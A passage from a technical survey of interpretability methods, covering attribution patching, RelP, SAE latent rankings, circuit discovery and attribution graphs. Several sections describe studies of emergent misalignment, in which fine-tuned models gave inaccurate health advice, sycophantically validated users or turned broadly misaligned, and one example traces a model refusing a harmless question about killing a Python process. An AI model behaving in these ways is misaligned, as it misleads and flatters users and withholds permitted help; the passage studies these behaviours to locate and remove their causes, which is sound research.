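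In GPT-2, that function is GELU(x) = x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose a neuron's input is −0.75. GELU is near its minimum there, so its slope is almost 0, and the gradient predicts that setting the input to 0 would change the neuron's output by less than 0.001. The true change is 0.170. RelP treats Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as a constant and uses it as the slope, which gives 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.170. The match is exact only because the reference value is 0. If the input changed to 1 instead, RelP would predict a change of 0.40, but the true change would be 1.01.

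Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 prompts from the John-and-Mary task, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, the correlation with exact patching was 0.195 for attribution patching and 0.992 for RelP. In GPT-2 large, the correlations were 0.006 and 0.956. RelP also did better on the residual stream in every model. For attention outputs, where attribution patching was usually accurate, the gains were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small RelP did slightly worse (0.962 against 0.979).

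RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2 7B, the largest model, at between 0.55 and 0.62. They were still higher than attribution patching's, but too low for the ranking to replace exact tests. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect estimate could still score a perfect 1. RelP is therefore better supported for ranking components than for measuring their effects. It also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

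Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with 10-point integrated gradients on SAE latents in Pythia 70M. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. They kept only the top-ranked latents and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The two methods did about equally well, but RelP needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang instead restore the next term of the Taylor expansion:

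estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is far too large to write out, since it has almost 17 million entries for an activation with 4,096 dimensions. But the formula needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute directly by differentiating g · δ. On Pythia 410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

A single correction is not enough for severe saturation. For the sigmoid at 6, it raises the estimate from 0.015 to only 0.059, because the curve is so flat there that even its second derivative carries little information about the steep part. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and applies the correction at each. With three steps, the estimate reaches 0.449.

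Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of their results and the number of backward passes required per head and prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching (cost 1) | One-step correction (cost 2) | Five-step correction (cost 10) | Integrated gradients, 10 points (cost 10) |
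|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too costly |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia 410M, because patching changed the activations so much that the correction overshot. Using five steps brought the error below that of attribution patching. With the same compute, the five-step correction and integrated gradients did not differ significantly on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

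Errors on factual questions remained high with every method. This is odd for integrated gradients, because Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time, so its estimates should have converged to the exact effects. But on Pythia 410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, so some of the remaining error may come from something other than the curve between the two activations. The table is better evidence of which methods are more accurate than of how large their errors are.

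The fast version of the correction can add error. Zhang and Wang define the correction for one component at a time, but describe computing Hδ for all components together and then taking each component's part. This brings in interactions between components, as moving them all together does in integrated gradients. On u × v, the plain gradient estimate for removing u is exact, at −1, and the shared correction would change it to −0.5.

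The correction may be most useful as a warning that an estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as suspicious. For the sigmoid the ratio is about 3, so the test flags the estimate even though one correction can't repair it. In Pythia 410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so a flag is a reason to run an exact test rather than discard the estimate.

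Such an error can move a head far down the ranking. One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names in the John-and-Mary task, has the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's ratio was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, not at the component itself. Their estimates for neurons got worse when they tried to correct them using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues, however, traced many misses to the softmax right next to the patched query or key. Both explanations can be right because the studies looked at different components. Queries and keys feed straight into a softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang studied the outputs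 of heads, which are added to the residual stream.

### Estimates for SAE latents

Most of this evidence concerns heads, neurons and whole layers. There are two reasons to expect better estimates for latents. First, ablating one latent usually changes the activation much less than replacing the whole activation does, so the straight-line assumption should cause less error. Second, a latent's strength is measured after the SAE's non-linear step. For neurons in Pythia 410M, measuring after the activation function instead of before it reduced the typical error of attribution patching from 35% to 4%.

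Zhang and Wang tested attribution directly on latents, using published SAEs for two layers of GPT-2 small. They compared it with exact patching for about 2,500 latents per layer on the John-and-Mary task and found correlations above 0.999 in both layers. The second-order correction reduced the average error by more than 80%, but that error was already small. The result is encouraging for ranking latents with the plain formula, though it covers one small model and one task, and a few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation. Attribution could still badly underestimate latents that act mainly through a saturated attention head.

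### Ranking, checking and looking for misses

A reasonable procedure is to rank all the latents by attribution, confirm the top ones with exact interventions, and test a sample of the low-ranked ones.

Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" The metric might be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "You" at the start of the answer. A researcher takes the reference values from the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", computes the attribution of every latent active on either prompt, and ranks the latents by the absolute value of their attribution. They then patch the top 50 or so one at a time, with the controls described in the previous section.

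These exact tests remove the false positives. Kramár and colleagues note that false negatives are harder to deal with, because an important feature with a low estimate is never tested. Testing a random sample of the rest helps, but many important features can still be missed. If none of 200 randomly chosen low-ranked latents has a noticeable effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the others do, which could still be 1,500 out of 100,000. It makes sense to draw part of the sample from latents with a large change in strength but a small slope, since saturation produces this combination.

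Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run provides information about all the components at once. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

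Exact tests on a sample can also improve the estimates for everything left untested. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied attention heads and neurons. They made 256 exact measurements per layer on each prompt, spreading some evenly over the ranking and using the rest on the top-ranked neurons. They then added the median error from the evenly spread sample to every untested estimate. For example, if the sampled errors were −0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, they would add 0.03, and the one extreme error would not affect the correction.

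In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure more of the top-ranked neurons. It also helped in Qwen3 32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative, because the estimates got worse in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead. A version that reused errors from earlier prompts was less dependable. It cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% for one model on the John-and-Mary task.

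These corrections do little to improve the search itself. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, and adding the same number to every untested estimate can't change the ranking of those estimates. The correction is more useful for estimating how much many small effects contribute in total. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested it on SAE latents.

More accurate estimates can still miss redundant features. If the refusal depends on max(u, v) and u is slightly larger, the slope for v is zero, so v gets no attribution. A spot check by exact ablation of v alone would miss it too. The researcher would need to ablate u and then recompute the gradients, because v's slope becomes 1 once u is gone. This takes only one more round of attribution for each feature removed, so it is worth doing for the few strongest latents on the list.

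## Why the most active features are often not the causal ones

Unlike attribution, a ranking by activity does not measure how strongly the output responds to each latent. Researchers usually rank latents by how much more active they are when a behaviour occurs, or by how closely their activity correlates with the behaviour across many prompts. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 tested how often changing the latents ranked highly by these methods affects the behaviour.

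### OpenAI's comparison of two rankings

Researchers at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They listed the SAE latents whose activation changed most after such training, then steered with each one while a language model graded the responses. This is how they found a latent for a misaligned persona. But steering with every latent would have taken too much compute, so they tested none outside the list. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

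Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, built the list from attribution instead. They used prompts that a single model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and paired a bad completion with a good one for each prompt. They estimated how much each latent's activity on the prompt raised the probability of each completion, then averaged the difference, bad minus good, over all pairs.

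Both completions follow the same prompt, so a latent's activity on the prompt is the same for both, and only the slopes can differ. Suppose latent A is 3 units above its mean, and each unit raises the log-probability of either completion by 0.2. Its attribution is 0.6 for both, so the difference is 0. Latent B is only 1 unit above its mean, but each unit raises the log-probability of the bad completion by 0.3 and lowers that of the good one by 0.1. Its attributions are 0.3 and -0.1, so the difference is 0.4. Sorting the latents by activity would put A first, although A does not favour the bad completion over the good one.

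Their first case study used a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They used 35 pairs of completions to select the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Many of the top latents had directions close to those of tokens such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between this model and a separate aligned one.

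They then steered with the latents on both lists, suppressing them in the misaligned model and strengthening them in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the responses. More latents on the attribution list than on the other list could reduce or increase misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The second case study gave the same result. It used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

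Part of this advantage may come from the fact that the attribution list is built by comparing good and bad completions of the same prompt, while the activation list is built by comparing two models that may also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to work even less well after broader training, when a model learns many things at once.

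Steering an aligned model shows only that a latent can cause the behaviour, so suppressing the latent in the misaligned model is a closer test of what caused the original completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish gradients, which identify the latents that could do most to produce a completion, from attribution, which also requires the latent to have been active. They therefore recommend computing attribution on completions the model itself produced.

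The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both case studies. Steering an aligned model with it also produced more bad behaviour than steering with any other latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the latent as long-form political argument, but described the steered responses as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. A researcher who had seen only the top texts might have labelled it "political commentary" and had little reason to suspect it in either model.

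### A top-ranked latent that does almost nothing

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested rankings of latents by how their activity varies with the output. The tests used published SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. One ranking, FDFI, scores each latent by how much its activity reveals about the answer's log-probability, accounting for latents that vary together.

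Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer.

Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activations about four times as much as ablating the 23rd did, but in a direction that hardly affected this answer. On a standardised scale, gradient estimates predicted rises of 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the true rises of 0.015 and 0.201.

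The example is only an illustration, because Guo and colleagues chose it after their main analysis, using a rule that limited the choice to cases where attribution had done better than FDFI. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd latent raised the answer's probability by only about 0.01.

### What ordinary prompts don't reveal

Guo and colleagues also proved that, in general, no statistic computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can determine what an intervention will do. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and three prompts give (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. Here are three models that fit these results:

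| Model | Outputs on the three prompts | Effect of adding 1 to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| y = x₁ + 5x₂ | 1, 2, 3 | +5 |
| y = x₁ − 5x₂ | 1, 2, 3 | −5 |

The three models agree on every prompt because x₂ is always 0. Any correlation, probe or ranking computed from these prompts would therefore be the same for all three, so it couldn't even show whether steering along x₂ would raise or lower the output. More prompts would help only if x₂ were nonzero in some of them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identified when data of this kind can't determine it.

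How much this matters in practice depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. Each group in the test data had at most eleven prompts, and the differences between eleven activations can span at most ten dimensions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would span more dimensions, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model's activations are confined to so few.

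The limit also applies only to someone who can't look inside the model. In the example, a single backward pass would show whether the slope along x₂ is 0, 5 or −5. This is a good reason to calculate the slope instead of inferring it from a correlation.

### Why a correlation can overstate an effect

Even when activations vary along a direction across the prompts, correlation can give a poor estimate of the direction's effect. To measure the error, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicted the answer's log-probability from the last-token activation's projection onto a latent's direction. They used the probe's slope to predict the effect of an intervention, and proved that the difference between this prediction and the gradient estimate is the sum of three terms.

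One reason a probe can misjudge a feature's causal effect is curvature. Suppose the output is σ(x − 5), where σ is the sigmoid function, and x is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest. The output rises from 0.007 to 0.993, so the probe's slope is about 0.099. But the curve's slope at both points is only 0.0066, so a small change in x would have about a fifteenth of the effect that the probe's slope implies.

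Features that vary together contribute another term. If two coordinates are always equal and only one affects the output, a probe on the other still has a slope of 1, even though changing that coordinate alone does not affect the output. SAEs make this problem more likely because splitting and absorption can spread a concept over several latents.

The remaining term matters for ablation because ablation removes different amounts on different prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, a latent has a strength of 10 and the output has a slope of 1 along the latent's direction, and that both are 0 on the other prompts. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 10 on that one prompt, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average strength, 1, by the average slope, 0.1, gives a fall of only 0.1. For 17–52% of latents in Guo and colleagues' data, depending on the model, the part of the estimate that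 this multiplication misses was larger than the part it captures.

### How large the errors were

For the latents that FDFI selected, the gradient estimate of a small steering effect was typically only 3–5% of what the probe's slope implied. Guo and colleagues also steered with the latents that had the steepest probe slopes for each task, up to 380 across the four models. The probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 130 to 400, and the gradient estimate was closer to the true effect for every latent. But when the researchers pushed activations by five times the highest strength that a latent reached on the test prompts, the gradient estimate was wrong by more than half for most of the FDFI latents.

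They then ablated latents one at a time and compared the true change in the answer's log-probability with the two predictions:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with true effect, gradient | Correlation with true effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
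| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe seems to do worse than a coin toss, partly because of how Guo and colleagues scored it. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any latent inactive there, and they counted such predictions as wrong. The ablation, however, removed the latent at every token except the first. Probes that read an average over the whole prompt rarely had this problem, but their predictions still differed in sign from the gradient estimate for 16–54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of average.

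The gradient's advantage in predicting the sign of an effect is therefore real but smaller than the table suggests. In the Gemma models, gradients also predicted the sign much more reliably than the size.

A researcher choosing latents to test may care more about the ranking than about the exact predictions. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect. When they pushed each latent by an amount equal to its highest strength, attribution ranked the right latent first in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would have picked it in about 3. However, they calculated attribution on the same prompts they used for steering.

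They also chose sets of up to ten latents and ablated each set on new prompts. In all 28 cases, the attribution sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. The attribution sets had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 cases, but this advantage wasn't statistically clear, and in Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average. The test measured only the size of the effect, which the attribution sets were chosen to maximise. It seems a careful statistical ranking can find a group of latents that matters without showing which matters most.

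### Latents that rarely fire

Rankings across many prompts can also favour latents that fire often. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used 20 SAEs of four types to examine whether these latents are the important ones. They counted a latent as causal if its average attribution was above a threshold.

In three of the four types of SAE, latents that fired rarely were more likely to count as causal, with rank correlations between firing rate and causal role ranging from −0.70 to −0.10. The three were standard ReLU SAEs, gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is) and SAEs trained with p-annealing, a sparsity penalty that changes shape during training. In TopK SAEs, the correlation was +0.74, so latents that fired often were more likely to count as causal.

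The negative correlations are surprising because a latent scores 0 on every prompt where it does not fire, which should lower the averages of rare latents. But a large effect can make up for this. If a latent fires on 1% of prompts with an attribution of 5 each time, its average is 0.05. A latent that fires on half of all prompts with an attribution of 0.02 averages 0.01. Sarkar and Deka explain the TopK result by the SAEs' selection rule, which links how often a latent fires to how strong it is, and attribution rises with strength.

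This evidence is fairly weak. The correlation across all 20 SAEs was 0.24, well below the 0.70 threshold Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. And "causal" here means a high attribution score, not a measured effect. In a check on Gemma 2 2B, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. The result is a reason not to discard rare latents, but it doesn't show that they are usually causes.

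Sarkar and Deka also found that the number of active latents grew much faster with dictionary size than the number of causal ones. When the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B went from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, the number that fired on ordinary text grew by a factor of 15.6, to about 250,000. The number of latents with attribution above a fixed threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427.

Feature splitting may explain part of this difference. If a larger SAE divides one influential latent into four, each may fall below the threshold even though their combined effect is the same. The result also depends on the threshold. When the threshold was a tenth as high, the number of causal latents grew 21-fold.

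A latent may even control a feature without ever firing for it. In a toy model Bal built, some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE used one latent for each such pair. The latent fired for only one of the two features because the encoder set negative values to zero, but forcing the latent to a negative value produced the second feature. A researcher looking for active latents would have missed this one whenever the second feature was present.

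### When a label doesn't match the effect

Labels usually describe the texts that activate a latent, so a label can be accurate without describing what the latent does. Hoang and colleagues cite Durmus and co-workers, who found that changing a latent can affect behaviour in ways you wouldn't expect from the texts that activate it. They also cite Arad and co-workers, who distinguish latents that mainly detect a pattern in the input from those with a recognisable effect on the output. Selecting latents by activity alone can miss the ones that produce a desired output.

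Hoang and colleagues found that removing a latent rarely has a consistent effect across contexts, which suggests that many latents have no single effect for a label to describe. Of 239 latents selected for copying, translation and similar tasks in three SAEs, only 3 pushed the logits in a consistent direction. Among latents for facts about countries, 14 out of 1,167 did so in the TopK SAE and 5 out of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE.

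A "France" latent could be accurately labelled and still have different effects in different prompts. Removing it might raise the logits of other countries in a prompt about where a city is, and those of other languages in a prompt about what language people speak. Someone who wanted to suppress mentions of France would need to know both effects, and the texts that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't show either. A label should therefore list the activating texts and the measured effects separately, along with the prompts used to measure those effects.

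Sarkar and Deka also compared the 20 highest-attribution latents with 20 others. A small language model rated the meanings of the high-attribution latents as less coherent by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The sample is too small to show that causal latents are harder to interpret, but the result gives no reason to expect that the latents with the clearest labels matter most.

### When activity rankings are still useful

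Checking which latents are active is a good way to narrow the search. An SAE may have 2 million latents, of which only a few hundred are active on a given token. If the reference value is zero, researchers can leave out the inactive latents, unless they want to find latents that could change the behaviour when steered.

Activity that recurs across varied prompts is more informative than strong activity on a single prompt. Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, which varied in wording and answer. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of trigger words, and the model had to find the triggers in a list and give the right label. Ablating nine of these latents in a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

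Ablating the selected latents hurt performance more than ablating the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, although the gap was sometimes small. On the word-copying task with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected latents and 98.3% after ablating the controls. The controls probably weren't perfectly matched, because the selection had already taken most of the latents that were active as often as the selected ones. Still, the results show that ranking latents by activity can find a group of causal latents if the prompts vary everything except the task.

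Activity rankings are also useful when no gradient is available, such as when a judge grades the whole response and the grade can't be differentiated with respect to the activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoided this by using the probability of completions that already showed the behaviour. A researcher who can't do the same can still compare activity between good and bad responses, then steer with the top candidates.

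Finally, a monitor can rely on a feature that doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the feature is reliably active when the behaviour occurs. A researcher building a monitor should therefore choose features by how well they detect the behaviour on new examples, while someone who wants to remove the behaviour should rank features by attribution on prompts that show it.

Attribution also depends on the choice of prompts. Sarkar and Deka looked for 56 latents in Pythia 70M that earlier researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement. On prompts for that task, 55 of them were in the top 5% by attribution, but on general text the ranking recovered only 4% of them.

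## Tracing how causal features connect

Suppose ablations show that latent A in layer 3 and latent B in layer 10 both contribute to an answer. They might contribute separately, or B might be active only because of A. Barez and colleagues note that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours arise from components working together across layers. A circuit describes these interactions as a graph whose nodes are features or components and whose edges show how strongly each node affects later ones.

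### Measuring one connection

Gradients can estimate the effect carried by an edge:

edge effect = (change in A) × (slope of B with respect to A) × (slope of the metric with respect to B)

Suppose A is 2 units above its reference value, each unit of A raises B by 0.5, and each unit of B raises the metric by 1.5. The edge from A to B then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 to the metric. If A's total estimated effect is 2.1, the other 0.6 reaches the output without passing through B.

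A may also affect B through a latent C in layer 6. If the slope of B includes this route, the same effect will appear twice in the graph, once on the edge from A to B and again on the edges through C. Researchers can avoid this by blocking the gradient through the layers in between, so that each edge shows only a direct effect.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and co-workers build circuits from SAE latents. They train SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each of these activations equals its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, so splitting it into these parts doesn't change the model's output. At every token position, each latent and each reconstruction error becomes a node.

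They then use integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the metric, and keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold. They do the same for the edges between those nodes. If the prompts share a template, they average the effects separately for each token position. Otherwise, the same latent may fire in different places, so they sum its effects across positions before averaging over prompts.

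The error nodes hold the parts of the activation that the dictionary missed, which made up 1–15% of the variance. Without these nodes, the graph would omit any effect of those parts. However, each error node is a whole vector with no label.

Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia 70M predicts the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". In the circuit they found, some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" and helped carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

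They also used a circuit to repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. Gender perfectly predicted profession in its training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A human reviewer inspected the latents in the circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its answers matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

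### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit leaves out most of the model, so researchers need to measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Faithfulness is the share that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4.0 on the metric, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because the ablation may remove components that work against the behaviour. The scores are usually averages over many prompts, so a faithfulness of 0.8 could also come from a circuit that works fully on most prompts and fails on the rest.

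Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else. They apply the same formula, which gives 0 for a complete circuit. If the ablated model scores 1.55, the result is 1.05/3.5, or 0.3, so 30% of the behaviour lies outside the circuit.

The two numbers don't have to add up to 1. In the earlier example of max(u, v), a circuit containing only u has a faithfulness of 1, and so does the rest of the model.

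A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is adequate on its own. Removing nodes one at a time is not enough to check this. Suppose a circuit has three nodes that contribute +3, +2 and −2 to a score, and a circuit counts as adequate if its score is between 2 and 4. Removing the first, second or third node gives a score of 0, 1 or 5, so every node seems necessary. Yet the first node is adequate alone, because the other two cancel out.

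In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance on verb agreement, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the SAEs because their circuits include error nodes, each of which can carry as much information as a whole activation. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance. The circuit the researchers interpreted for the "athlete" sentences had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so their account explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

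Mueller and co-workers published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that MIB gives higher scores to circuits that preserve task performance with fewer components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on MIB in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and relevance patching (RelP) did best. A method with a high score finds compact, faithful circuits, but other circuits might score just as well.

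### Attribution graphs

SAE latents are awkward to connect through an MLP, a problem that transcoders avoid. The difficulty arises because each latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how latents affect each other on one prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper led by Jack Lindsey.

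The researchers first build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's latents take the place of the MLPs. Error nodes make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output on the chosen prompt. The researchers also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and tokens, plus a constant.

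Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the input to a "Texas" latent is 6. A "Dallas" latent might contribute 4 of this, a "state" latent 1.5 and an error node 0.5. These contributions are the edges, and they are exact within the replacement model because everything else is fixed.

The software library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on the other active latents and the output logits. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. They then test the pruned graph by changing latents and observing how the model's output changes. For example, if the graph shows that a "Texas" latent contributes to the answer "Austin", suppressing that latent should make "Austin" less likely.

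These checks are necessary because the graph describes a simplified model. With attention frozen, a graph for the John-and-Mary task could show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence without showing why the head attended to Mary instead of John. Because the attention weights and active latents change with the prompt, a graph for Dallas may not describe how the model answers the same question about Chicago.

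Researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues questioned whether researchers need a trained dictionary to find small circuits. They note that many earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but these come after a matrix that mixes the hidden layer's neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the hidden layer's neurons were about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed that gap.

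The experiments used the same four kinds of verb-agreement sentence as *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, so they estimated the edges between the top 1,000. Using only direct effects gave better circuits than including effects that pass through other neurons. But reaching a faithfulness of 0.8 still took about 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read.

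They then repeated the Dallas example from Lindsey's companion paper. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Lindsey and co-workers found with transcoders in a different model. Rescaling a group's activations changed Llama's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model give the state instead of its capital.

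So a dictionary isn't always necessary to find a small set of units that control a behaviour. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and need no extra training. A dictionary may still make the circuit easier to interpret, since Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left 234 others out of their account. Comparisons that claim a dictionary gives smaller circuits should include hidden-layer neurons as a baseline.

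### How the ablation method changes the circuit

Which units seem to belong in a circuit depends on what replaces them during ablation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each question by their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing them reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 neurons were nearly additive, and the same neurons also mattered on new questions.

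But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The activations were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and differed by only about 0.1 between questions. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular city. A circuit for the task would include them if it were found with zero ablation, but not with resample ablation.

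Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence with ACDC, an automated method that works backwards from the output and removes edges whose ablation changes the predictions by less than a threshold. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, with the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when it replaced activations with values from altered prompts and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. The order in which it visited the attention heads in each layer also affected which edges it kept. Under zero ablation, only 302 of the 6,951 edges found in any run appeared in every run.

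### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit may still describe only some of a task's prompts, or consist of components that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests both possibilities with five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution. They defined the task's circuit as the units in at least half of these lists.

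Reuse is the share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit with the average lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the median reuse and the average specificity gap.

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
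| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

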